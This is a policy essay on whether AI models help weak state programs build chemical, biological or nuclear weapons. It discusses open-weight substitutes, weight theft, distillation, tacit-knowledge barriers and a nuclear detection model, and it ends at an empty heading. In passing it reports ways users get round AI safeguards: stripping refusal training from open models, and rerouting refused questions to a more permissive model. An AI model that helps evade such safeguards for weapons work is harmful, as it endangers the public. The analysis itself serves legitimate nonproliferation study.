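Deterrence is less reliable than the priority argument requires, at least for chemical weapons and covert poisons. Iraq and Syria both used their chemical weapons. South Africa and Rhodesia poisoned guerrillas, mostly without anyone noticing. A government that expects to escape detection has little reason to fear retaliation. The record is much better for nuclear weapons, which no state has used since 1945. A program can also cause harm without a weapon being used, because a government may take more risks against its neighbours once it has one.

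Companies may have been right to start with novices, since a company with one testing team cannot study every group at once. The priority argument is a reason to study states later, but unlike the claim that states gain little, it gives no reason to expect reassuring results.

### Other ways to get a model

The beyond-safeguards claim is that a company's controls on its own model hardly matter, because a government will use a different model or take a copy. The table lists the main alternatives.

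| Alternative | What a program needs | What the original developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's hosted model | An account, perhaps under a false identity | Warn the other company |
| An open-weight model | Suitable computers and staff to run them | Almost nothing after release |
| An imitation trained on the original's answers | A laboratory willing to copy the original on a large scale | Detect and interrupt the copying |
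| A domestic model | A national AI industry | Nothing |
| Stolen weights | Skilled hackers and suitable computers | Prevent the theft, but little afterwards |

Few governments with struggling programs could train a model anywhere near as good as the best ones, so open-weight models are their most important alternative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can often remove the training that makes the model refuse requests. Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests of two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

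Price is not a major obstacle either. AISI estimates that one long simulated cyberattack cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for their hosted models. A secret program would probably prefer to use its own computers. It would then need hardware and someone competent to maintain it, a real but modest demand for a government.

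Theft would give a weapons program a stronger model than any it could download. Anthropic does not claim that its security would keep out state-backed thieves. It removed some dangerous material from Claude's training data, but thinks a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo the effect with further training. Anthropic thus accepts almost explicitly that states lie beyond safeguards, though only states with good hackers.

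Distillation, or copying a model by training on its answers, can give open models some of the abilities of hosted ones. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of running covert distillation campaigns. It attributes the largest to Alibaba and counted more than 151 million exchanges in that campaign between May and July 2026. Anthropic's research suggests that a copy can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so independent confirmation would be valuable. If the account is right, training on hosted models' answers is helping their substitutes catch up.

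### How far open models trail

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models now range from three to seven months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, which combines many tests, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives more recent figures for particular skills.

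| Source | Date | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models against the state of the art | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

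AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's October figure does not establish that the gap has since widened, because the two organisations used different tests and Epoch AI's figure is for a different model, GLM-5.3.

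The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, but found it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns against assuming the lag will stay the same, because two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps it had seen, and nobody knows how soon open models will match them.

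None of these figures measures weapons work. Epoch AI's index reflects general ability, and a high score doesn't require much knowledge of how chemical production fails. Cyber tasks take place entirely on computers, where a model can try something, get the result within seconds and try again. Staff in a weapons program may wait weeks for the result of an experiment, and they have to carry out the work correctly. AISI states that its results support no inferences about other abilities. The furniture test is the closest of the five to measuring guidance for hands-on work, but it is still very different from work in a production plant.

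The lag in useful help to a weapons program would be longer than these figures if open-weight developers had less specialised scientific material to train on, and shorter if the closed model refused to answer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. An open model that is six months behind but answers may be more useful to a program than a better model that refuses, in which case the effective lag is zero.

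### What a delay of months is worth

Successful nuclear projects begun after 1970 took 17 years on average, so a six-month delay is only about 3% of that time. Iraq's biological program needed about five years to get from a fresh start to filled munitions, and six months is about 10% of that.

Safeguards that delay a program's access to a model usually delay its finishing date by less. Suppose a program has R months of work left, a model would multiply its speed by s, and safeguards delay access by d months. The program finishes after d + (R − d)/s months instead of R/s, which is d × (1 − 1/s) months later. If the model doubles the program's speed and arrives six months late, the program finishes three months late, however much work it had left. A program that makes no progress without the model finishes the full six months late.

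A delay of months can still matter when outside events set a deadline. Iraq filled its biological munitions only shortly before the 1991 war, so a six-month delay might have left it with none. A program can also run out of time because its regime falls, inspectors arrive or bombing destroys its plant. Such events are common enough in the history of these programs that a short delay has some value, even though nobody can plan a safeguard around them.

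AISI treats the lag mainly as time for defenders to prepare. This makes sense for cyberattacks, because a company can use the best closed models to find and fix its weak points before attackers have equally good models. Biological defence is much harder to improve in a few months, and Anthropic finds it hard to imagine AI-assisted countermeasures outweighing AI-assisted risks in biology, so the same delay gives less protection. For nuclear and missile programs, governments could use the time to warn suppliers or tighten export controls, but they would first need to know what help had become available.

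### What safeguards can still do

Safeguards can hinder a government even when they cannot stop it. Hiding a program's location, replacing banned accounts and dividing questions among several models all take staff time, and each step creates another chance of exposure. A well-run intelligence service would barely notice the effort, but it would be a greater burden for a program that already has too few competent people.

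Blocking can also push users towards weaker models. Anthropic's classifiers confined one influenza researcher to the company's least capable models, and Anthropic judged their help to be mostly clerical. But a platform that Anthropic had banned returned within days, and later sent the questions Claude would refuse to another company's more permissive model. Blocking leaves the user with worse help only if the other available models are weaker or also refuse, so its benefit depends heavily on what the rest of the industry does.

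Detecting a weapons program may be worth more than delaying it. Outsiders have badly misjudged many programs, including the Soviet one, and a company that hosts a model can sometimes see what a program is working on and where it is stuck. Anthropic argues that providers learn things about threats that even governments don't know. It describes a researcher who inadvertently disclosed secrets while writing progress reports for a national research program. Anthropic has shared some of its findings with government authorities, which can use sanctions, diplomacy and intelligence operations, tools that no company has.

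However, strict filters may reduce what a company can observe, because it can't monitor users who switch to open-weight models on private computers. The Yemeni group that used Claude to write missile guidance software had already built simulation tools that work offline, so Anthropic can no longer follow that part of the project. A company could leave some accounts open to learn more about a weapons program, but it would then be helping that program, and Anthropic bans the accounts instead.

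The activity a company sees is also hard to interpret. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even an honest user may not know what the work is for. Most researchers at the Soviet organisation Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

### The cost to legitimate research

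Another reason companies don't block everything a state program could use is that ordinary scientists need much of it. As of February, Anthropic had aimed its strongest classifiers at known weapons and had not extended them to every use that might contribute to a novel one. It argued that extending them that far could seriously harm society by holding back beneficial life sciences research. It was unsure whether any way of reducing the risk to a very low level would justify that harm.

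Unlike the claim that states lie beyond safeguards, this argument accepts that a company could withhold the help but questions whether it should. It has some force because more than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's connections to scientific literature in the previous 28 days. A filter that blocked whole fields of biology to catch a few dozen worrying projects would disrupt the work of a large share of those scientists. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells its models to life science companies, but academic researchers would face much of the same disruption.

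The argument that safeguards against states would block too much legitimate research is weaker for struggling programs than for advanced ones, because it concerns novel weapons, where dangerous research looks most like ordinary discovery. A government trying to copy an old weapon would ask many questions that classifiers already block for novices, and Anthropic has judged the resulting loss of legitimate uses acceptable. Questions about production are harder to tell apart from legitimate ones. Iraq used a livestock vaccine factory for its biological program, and questions about running such a plant are much the same whatever it makes.

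Companies can reduce the burden of filters by letting vetted users past them. By February Anthropic had allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions and had given others to a few hundred people, not counting its service for Americans with security clearances. In September it concluded that such programs are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities, because a classifier cannot reliably infer a user's intent from a technical question. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public, but copiers may simply have chosen easier targets. Vetting shifts the burden to scientists who have trouble proving who they are, including those at small institutes and in countries where the company does not operate.

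## The case that AI cannot supply what weak programs lack

Scholars who study failed weapons programs attribute the failures to a lack of experienced staff and competent managers, internal secrecy that left problems unsolved, and meddling by rulers. Some programs also could not get the materials they needed. These scholars rarely blame a shortage of information. If they are right, a model that answers questions well would have rescued few of these programs, and it matters much less that a government can get around a company's safeguards.

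### Practised skill in biology

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made this argument most fully for biological weapons. Her *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) disputes the common belief that knowledge of these weapons passes easily from one group to another. Her later book of the same title draws on archives and on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists.

She thinks analysts went wrong by borrowing their reasoning from the nuclear field, where a government without fissile material cannot build a bomb. Biological materials and equipment have civilian uses and are widely sold, so analysts concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make. In her view, the main barrier in biology is knowledge. A civilian biologist's skills do not transfer easily to weapons work, and experience with one organism helps little with another. A program that fails with its first choice and switches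 therefore has to start almost from the beginning.

In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives two examples of how long it takes to develop bioweapons expertise. Vector, a Soviet virus centre set up in the 1970s, hired leading virologists from Novosibirsk and had weapons scientists from another institute train them, but it still needed about five years to develop the necessary expertise. Veterans of the American programme told her that about two decades passed before they felt they knew enough about their agents. Their recollection of when they felt confident is weak evidence of when they could first have made a usable weapon.

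### The anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk

Her main example is the transfer of an anthrax weapon between two Soviet sites. The second site received 400 pages of documentation and a sample, and its staff tried for two years without success. They then asked the weapon's designers to join them, but still needed three more years, and the weapon they produced differed from the original.

She does not name the plant in the interview, but the story fits Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* lists it among the leading sites of Biopreparat. *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*, a history by the nonproliferation group NTI, says the plant took over anthrax work from a military institute in Sverdlovsk after a deadly accidental release there in 1979. Core specialists and equipment moved from Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987, and more specialists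 came from Kirov. The plant had developed its agent by 1988. Counting back five years from 1988 puts the start in 1983 and the designers' arrival in 1985, roughly consistent with NTI's dates. The interview transcript was machine-generated and carries a warning about errors, so the exact figures are less certain than the general story.

The example is powerful because the documents were so good. A struggling program that consults a language model is unlikely to get anything as specific as 400 pages written by the people who made the weapon. The three years with the designers are even more discouraging, because an AI adviser would presumably be a worse teacher than they were, having never done the work and being unable to stand at the bench.

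However, the staff may not have spent all five years learning. Equipment was still arriving in 1987, so some of the delay may have come from fitting out the plant. NTI also calls the result the Soviet Union's most deadly weapons-grade anthrax agent, so the staff may have been improving the weapon as well as copying it. These explanations are compatible with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that the difference came from the move itself, because people have to adapt a process to a new site and partly reinvent it.

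The Soviet staff also succeeded eventually. If a model had spared them the two failed years, they would have finished in three years instead of five, a 40% reduction. Nobody knows whether a model could have done that, but the example does not rule out a large gain.

*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, reaches a conclusion similar to hers, that a militarily useful weapon depends on skills that former weapons scientists built up over years, as well as on money, recipes and equipment.

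Kathleen Vogel, who worked with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on the interviews, found the same problem in civilian science when she studied a New York laboratory that synthesised poliovirus in the early 2000s. The work depended on one preparation step that students learn in ordinary courses. A Belgian researcher spent about a year in New York learning to do it well but could not repeat it at home, possibly because the water was different.

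In *Bioweapons proliferation*, Vogel (2006) also warns against relying too heavily on the idea of tacit knowledge and considers existing versions of it insufficient for assessing threats or designing policy. Biological technology keeps advancing and spreading, so a skill that was a barrier ten years ago may no longer be one. An analyst has to find out which skills a program needs and whether its staff have them.

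### Unwritten knowledge in bomb design

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. If design work stopped and nobody taught a new generation, a government working later from the old documents would have to reinvent much of the weapon. Physics Today quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly." The word "perhaps" allows for "weak" tacit knowledge, which a model could learn once somebody wrote it down.

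In The Independent, the two sociologists recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because Wigner expected the bomb to be simple to design. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, and much of their work was engineering that the physicists had not expected to be difficult.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, was founded in 1952 with access to all of Los Alamos's explicit knowledge, yet its first two tests failed (Dennis 2013, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*). One explosion did not even bring down the tower that held the device. But Livermore's designers were deliberately trying new materials and techniques, so their failures are limited evidence of how hard it would be to copy an old design.

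Dennis estimates that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. The United States had only about 50 such people at the height of the Cold War. A government that wants one crude bomb can manage with less skilled people, but they must still be able to judge whether a small change will ruin the weapon.

He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a program, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. This is a weaker claim than that information would not have saved the weak programs. If he is right, a model that saved time on trial and error would be useful.

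Experts disagree about how much time documents save. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the Soviet physicists who received American bomb designs from the spy Klaus Fuchs saved no time, because they had to redo the calculations and laboratory work they had hoped to skip. Physics Today rates such information much more highly, but nobody can know how long the Soviet bomb would have taken without Fuchs.

### Secrecy and loyal managers

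Secrecy makes these problems worse because it restricts the contact through which people learn from each other. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that such organisational problems limited small programs like South Africa's in the same way as large ones, and that they were especially severe in covert programs. Managers who fear discovery divide the work into compartments, so a scientist may not know that somebody in another building has already solved the same problem.

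Fear of leaks also affects who gets promoted. She told Hear This Idea that a dentist ran one of the South African program's facilities because he was loyal to the program's head, and that Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones. A manager who knows he is unqualified may increase secrecy to hide his failures.

A model running on the program's own computers could ease some of the problems caused by compartments, because staff could ask it general scientific questions without learning who else was involved. But its answers would not reflect what the next laboratory discovered last month unless the program gave it everyone's results, which would break down the compartments. A government confident in its security might accept that risk, but one that already divides its staff out of fear probably would not.

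### Rulers and AI advisers

Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the mismanagement of nuclear projects to the kind of state that runs them. Scientists can control their own work where rules protect the civil service from political interference. A strongman who dominates the state can easily overrule them, and the more he wants the bomb, the more he tends to interfere. Hymans finds that money does not explain the failures, since the countries that built the bomb had an average income per head of $3,773 when they started, compared with $5,520 for those that failed.

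China under Mao looks like a counterexample. It tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of schedule. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and, unlike the regime around him, put expertise ahead of political reliability. A less able manager might not have finished before the Cultural Revolution began in 1966. The case supports Hymans's view that management matters, but it also means that bad management is not a permanent barrier, since a dictatorship can have a well-run project if one capable official protects the scientists.

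Argentina better illustrates what an AI adviser could do about a bad ruler. In 1948 President Juan Perón chose Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, to lead a secret project on controlled nuclear fusion. Richter built a laboratory on a remote island and later announced success, but he had misread his experiment. A good model might well have given Perón reason to doubt Richter's claims. But Argentina already had competent physicists he could have asked, and he lost their support, including that of the head of the country's physics association, by backing Richter so completely.

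Saddam Hussein's nuclear scientists did not dare tell him about their delays. A model has no family or career that a ruler could threaten, but it can only assess the reports it receives, and staff who lie to a minister will also lie to a system that the minister reads. A ruler who dislikes the model's answer can rephrase the question or try another model. He may even interfere more if a plausible technical explanation gives him the confidence to overrule his scientists.

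An AI adviser would therefore probably help the ruler least in the programs that Hymans's explanation fits best. It might help junior staff more, because they could ask basic questions without admitting ignorance to a superior, as long as they trusted that nobody was reading their conversations. These are inferences from how earlier rulers behaved, and nobody has tested them on a weapons program.

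### Whether governments want biological weapons

Cross and Carus argue that technology has not been the main reason states start biological weapons programs. They reject what Vogel calls technologically deterministic thinking, the assumption that people will develop whatever they can. In their view, governments have mostly avoided biological weapons because these have little military use and, to a lesser extent, because other countries condemn them. Since the start of the twentieth century, only Japan has used them on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. Biology has advanced enormously in recent decades without any matching rise in the number of known state programs.

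On this argument, cheaper or better technical help would persuade few governments to start a weapons program, because a leader who sees no use for a biological weapon has no reason to want one sooner. Cross and Carus also think COVID-19 has made states less likely to release a contagious disease, since nobody could control where it spread.

The argument is weaker for governments that have already decided to build a weapon. If North Korea has a biological program, as the State Department believes, other countries' general lack of interest does not limit what AI could do for it. The argument also does not apply to nuclear weapons, which Cross and Carus distinguish from biological ones because nuclear weapons deter enemies and bring prestige.

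Technical difficulty may also partly explain the weapons' low military usefulness. Military leaders are unlikely to want a weapon that is unreliable in storage and unpredictable in use, but they might reconsider if scientists fixed those faults. Cross and Carus acknowledge that "capabilities—including potential capabilities—can shape intent." They also say that intelligence methods largely cannot detect small covert programs, so the low number of known programs is only moderately reassuring.

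Their point about usefulness is stronger for battlefield weapons than for covert ones. They expect governments that use biological weapons to use them for assassination, sabotage or attacks on an enemy's economy. A small program may be enough for these purposes, and it would have fewer people and stages to coordinate.

### What troubleshooting and agents could change

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) applied the barriers argument to language models. Information is only an early step, they wrote, and an attacker still needs materials, laboratory skills and a way to release the weapon. Of the studies they reviewed, none that compared models with the internet had reported a clearly significant gain from a model. Those studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so they are poor evidence about current ones, but the point about later steps applies whichever model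 a program uses.

The main objection is that a model, unlike the 400 pages at Stepnogorsk, can respond when a batch fails. Staff can describe what they did, and the model can suggest likely causes and revise its advice after the next attempt. Cross and Carus cite Brent and McKelvey (2025) for the opposing view that people have exaggerated how much protection tacit knowledge provides.

An interviewer asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about an automated helper that could look at a dish of cells and tell whether they were healthy. She doubted that a machine could contain that kind of knowledge. But a machine may be able to learn a skill from examples even if people cannot put it into words, since image recognition works without a verbal rule. Finding the examples is the harder problem, because most records of weapons production are secret, even though ordinary laboratories produce plenty of pictures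 and notes.

Her other, stronger reply is that new tools create new problems, and users need enough experience to tell whether the tool or their own work is at fault. Dennis recalls that each laboratory once depended on a technician with "golden hands" to make the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a common method of copying DNA, work, until manufacturers built much of that skill into machines. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that people still have to solve the problems that arise with those machines.

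An example from laser research suggests how far advice alone might go. Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire so good that Western colleagues suspected them of lying. After the Cold War, a visiting Russian scientist showed a British laboratory the trick, which was to grease a thread with oil from human skin. An AI model could have passed on this trick if somebody had written it down. But the British scientists still needed about a year of practice to match the results, and they may have persisted partly because they had seen that it was possible.

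AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks themselves, can write software, run simulations and search for suppliers. This could reduce the number of specialists a program needs, and a smaller team would be easier to keep secret. In an earlier experiment, a company's drug-discovery software listed tens of thousands of molecules that might work as chemical weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responded that nobody had made any of them or knew whether they could be made. An agent that designs molecules faster does not remove the difficulty of making them.

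The table gives a rough judgement of which barriers each kind of help could reduce.

| Barrier | Interactive troubleshooting | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how that people could write down | Potentially a large effect | Potentially a large effect on computer work |
| Skill of hand and eye | Faster correction of mistakes, but staff still need practice | Little effect unless machines do the handling |
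| Knowledge shared by a team | Little effect | Some help with records and coordination |
| Secrecy | Private answers to general questions | Smaller teams |
| Poor management and political interference | Little effect if leaders ignore advice | Little effect on leaders' decisions |
| Missing materials | Advice, but no goods | Faster searches, but somebody still has to obtain the goods |
| No clear military purpose | No direct effect | No direct effect |

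The value of these partial effects depends on how the barriers combine. Suppose a program has independent chances of 20% of acquiring the skills it needs, 30% of managing the work well and 50% of getting the materials. Its overall chance of success is 3%. If AI doubles the first figure, the overall chance doubles to 6%, even though the other barriers remain. But if management is certain to fail, the program will fail even with better technical advice.

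Libya's nuclear program was close to the second case, because it had too few capable staff to use even the equipment it had bought. Iraq's biological program was closer to the first. It had trained biologists, a dedicated plant and some filled munitions, so better advice on production might have helped it considerably before the 1991 war ended its work.

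## The case that struggling programs have the most to gain

On the third view of AI and weapons programs, technical advice helps most when a program has nearly everything else it needs. Iraq's biological program was in that position in 1990, when it mainly lacked people who had made such weapons before. A lone attacker who gets a correct answer from a model may have nowhere to try it, and one bad accident can end his plot, whereas a government program can repeat a failed experiment for years. An advanced program could use the same answer just as easily, but its staff probably knew it already.

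Few writers make the whole argument in one place, but *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats*, from the Center for Security Policy Studies at George Mason University, comes close. The center thought the language models of the time were unlikely to be much use to subject-matter experts, but it expected that better models could be critical to people and organisations with enough resources to develop and produce biological weapons. It was thinking partly of terrorist groups, although resources on that scale are more typical of governments.

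### What a model could supply

A weapons project draws on dozens of specialities, many of them unglamorous, such as statistics, corrosion and precise measurement. A small program will have gaps, especially if it hires only people whom the security service trusts, and a gap in even a minor field can delay the whole project. A model can give a chemist workable answers in a neighbouring field where the program has no specialist. Governments have often filled such gaps with foreigners, who can leave, talk to intelligence agencies or, like Libya's Egyptian employees, stop work. Using a model avoids these risks, although it can't stand beside a technician and show him what to do.

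Troubleshooting addresses a different barrier, inexperience in production. Unlike a beginner, a struggling program has records of its own failures. After three years of bad batches, for example, its staff have plenty of notes and measurements but no colleague who has seen the same fault before. A model could compare their notes with published accounts of similar faults in ordinary industry and suggest what to check next.

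A model's advice can be useful even if much of it is wrong. Suppose a fault has 20 possible causes and each takes a month to check. Checking them in random order takes ten and a half months on average. If a model reliably puts the real cause somewhere among its first five suggestions, the average falls to three months, even though four of the five are wrong. Someone without a laboratory cannot check any of the suggestions. The saving also depends on honest notes, which Saddam Hussein's nuclear scientists, for example, had reasons not to keep.

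With software, the barrier is a shortage of programmers and engineers. Weapons projects need code to analyse measurements, control machinery and guide missiles. Staff can run a program written by AI and see at once whether it works, so they depend less on an experienced person to judge it. Missile projects would probably gain the most from this help, and Anthropic has caught one group in Yemen using Claude for guidance software.

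Simulation reduces the need for expensive and conspicuous tests, but it may favour advanced programs. A simulation's accuracy is limited by the measurements it is based on, and governments that have tested many weapons have far more of these measurements. Allison and Herzog expect established nuclear powers to benefit from AI too, perhaps through new types of warhead.

Procurement involves a lot of office work, such as comparing catalogues, writing to suppliers in other languages and checking whether a machine suits its intended building. A model could do much of this for a program with few competent buyers. Libya might have learned from one that its electricity supply was too unsteady for equipment that ended up sitting in crates. Hersman and Nelson fear that AI will also help buyers conceal their activities. A model's advice makes goods easier to find and choose, but it may do little when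 a supplier refuses to sell.

All five kinds of help assume that a program can adopt a new tool, which weak programs have often failed to do. Alexander Montgomery, who concluded that Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, suggests that states may struggle to fit emerging technologies into their nuclear programs. Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from a centrifuge because it is a general-purpose commercial product, so most states probably already have people who are good at using it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations. Their reply is reasonable on whether anyone will know how to use AI, but less convincing on whether those users will recognise a bad answer, since that takes knowledge of the weapon.

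### Which struggling programs gain most

A program needs some ability of its own to use advice, and the weakest programs have the least. They may therefore not gain the most from AI assistance, even if weak programs gain because they lack a lot.

A simple formula shows how these two effects combine. Suppose a program has a share *s* of the abilities it needs, a model could supply a fixed fraction of the rest, and staff can use the help in proportion to what they already know. The gain is then proportional to *s* × (1 − *s*). This product is 0.09 for a program with 10% of the abilities, 0.25 for one with 50%, and 0.09 for one with 90%. Nobody has measured the real curve, and it could easily peak somewhere else. But any curve that rises and then falls like this one gives the largest gains to programs that are well past the beginning and still some way from a weapon.

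Iraq's biological program was in about that position, while Libya's nuclear program was near the bottom. The American centrifuge forecasts of the 1960s fit this pattern at the bottom but not in the middle, because they predicted the largest saving for highly industrial countries. But those countries, such as Sweden, had excellent engineers and no established centrifuge industry, so the forecasts suggest that the gain is largest for states with strong industry and little experience of the particular task.

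If Kemp is right that countries like Libya failed because they could not run a research project, their gains from AI are further limited, because a model provides technical answers more readily than the ability to run a project. The case for large gains is therefore much stronger for a reasonably organised program with a technical problem than for a chaotic one.

### An invented example

Suppose two governments want the same weapon. In this invented example, the weak program needs three years for design, five to solve production problems, and four for procurement and politics. The strong program needs one year for each stage. AI makes design three times as fast and halves the time spent on production problems, but has no effect on procurement or politics.

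| Stage | Weak, without AI | Weak, with AI | Strong, without AI | Strong, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 years | 1 year | 1 year | 4 months |
| Production problems | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Procurement and politics | 4 years | 4 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Total | 12 years | 7.5 years | 3 years | About 1.8 years |

The two programs save almost the same share of their time, 38% for the weak one and 39% for the strong one, but the weak program saves 4.5 years and the strong one about 1.2. Both comparisons are correct, and people who disagree about who gains more from AI may be using different ones. The number of years saved is more useful to a foreign government deciding how soon to worry.

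The percentages are nearly equal partly because design and production, the work AI can speed up, happen to take two-thirds of the time in both programs. A weak program that spent ten of its twelve years on procurement and politics would save a much smaller percentage of its time than the strong one.

Delays that AI cannot shorten also matter more once a program has AI. Procurement and politics take a third of the weak program's time without AI and more than half with it. Even if design and production took no time, the weapon would still be four years away. A government trying to stop the program would then get more from export controls and sanctions than from making the AI's technical advice slightly worse.

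If AI helps only with design, the weak program's 12 years become 10, a saving of 17%, and the strong program's three years become about 2.3, a saving of 22%. The weak program still saves more time, two years against eight months, but its proportional gain is smaller because production takes up more of its schedule. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* notes that many assessments have concentrated on the design stage. An assessment that finds a big improvement in design could considerably overstate the gain to a program stuck on production.

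### Why the chance of success may matter more

Calculating the gain in years assumes that both programs eventually finish, but many programs never do. Suppose war, a change of regime or a loss of interest gives each program a 10% chance of ending unfinished in any year.

| | Weak program's chance of finishing | Strong program's chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 28% | 73% |
| AI helps with design only | 35% | 78% |
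| AI helps with design and production | 45% | 82% |

With the full help, the weak program's chance rises by 17 percentage points and the strong program's by about 10. The difference comes entirely from how long each program takes, since far more can go wrong in 12 years than in three.

AI could also let a program solve a problem it would otherwise never solve. Only three of the nine settled nuclear projects in Hymans's later group succeeded. If better technical help had raised the chance of success from one in three to one in two, nine such projects would have produced four or five nuclear powers instead of three. An advanced program can gain almost nothing in this way because it already has the weapon. But many of the failures had causes unrelated to technical advice, including American pressure on South Korea and the Israeli strike on Syria, so the effect could be much smaller.

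A weak program's gain also changes more for neighbouring countries, because they now face a government that has the weapon. A strong program's rivals already plan for its weapon, and the time it saves only brings a better version sooner. Weak programs aren't the greater danger in every case, though, since a small improvement at an institution the size of the Soviet biological complex could threaten far more people than a small country's first crude munition.

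### A model of hiding and finding nuclear programs

The invented example leaves out the people looking for the program. These people are central to a mathematical model that Allison and Herzog published in late 2025 on how AI could affect the spread of nuclear weapons. The two present their model as a way to organise the question rather than a forecast.

The model has two main variables. P(t) stands for proliferation-enabling technology at time *t*, which includes AI, 3D printing and simulation software. D(t) stands for detection-enhancing technology, such as satellites, sensors and software that searches trade records. Subtracting one from the other gives the Relative Advantage Index:

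RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

A positive index favours the government hiding a program, and a negative one favours those trying to find it. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30.

P then grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly as it nears a ceiling of 120. The ceiling represents material limits, such as the supply of uranium, that even a perfect design cannot overcome. D rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear work in 1991. In the standard version, D gains five points in year three and four more in year seven. In a more ambitious version, called a detection "moonshot," it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six.

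Another formula turns the index into the chance that outsiders detect a program:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

(This version matches the article's explanation. An earlier equation in the article has the opposite sign, which would make detection more likely as hiding got easier.) The chance of detection is 98% when the index is −10, 55% when it is zero, and 12% when it is +10. It never falls below 10%, because a leak or a lucky observation is always possible. The moonshot makes the curve steeper, with 0.6 in place of 0.4.

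Allison and Herzog then multiply the chance of escaping detection by the rate at which states secretly try to build a bomb, which they set at 0.05 a year, or one attempt every 20 years. Adding up the result over ten years gives R, the expected number of undetected attempts. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

They run the model for three speeds of AI progress. "Limited AI" assumes that AI systems level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, "Disruptive AI" assumes steady commercial progress, and "Transformative AI" assumes that AI keeps speeding up its own development. In another version, a large technological lead causes more states to make an attempt, and the rate of attempts rises towards four times its normal level once the index passes about 40.

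| Scenario | Enabling technology doubles every | R, standard detection | R, moonshot | R, standard detection and tempted states | R, moonshot and tempted states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

With standard detection and no extra temptation, the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years is 16% under Limited AI, 23% under Disruptive AI and 33% under Transformative AI. If a technological lead tempts more states to try, the chance under Transformative AI rises to 76%.

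Better detection works well when technology progresses slowly but barely helps when progress is fastest. In the formulas' Limited AI scenario, enabling technology overtakes standard detection after a little more than six years, but the moonshot keeps detection ahead for the whole decade. In the Transformative AI scenario, enabling technology overtakes standard detection after about 13 months, and the moonshot delays this by only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that at that speed, governments would do better to restrict the spread of the technology and reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

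### What the model assumes

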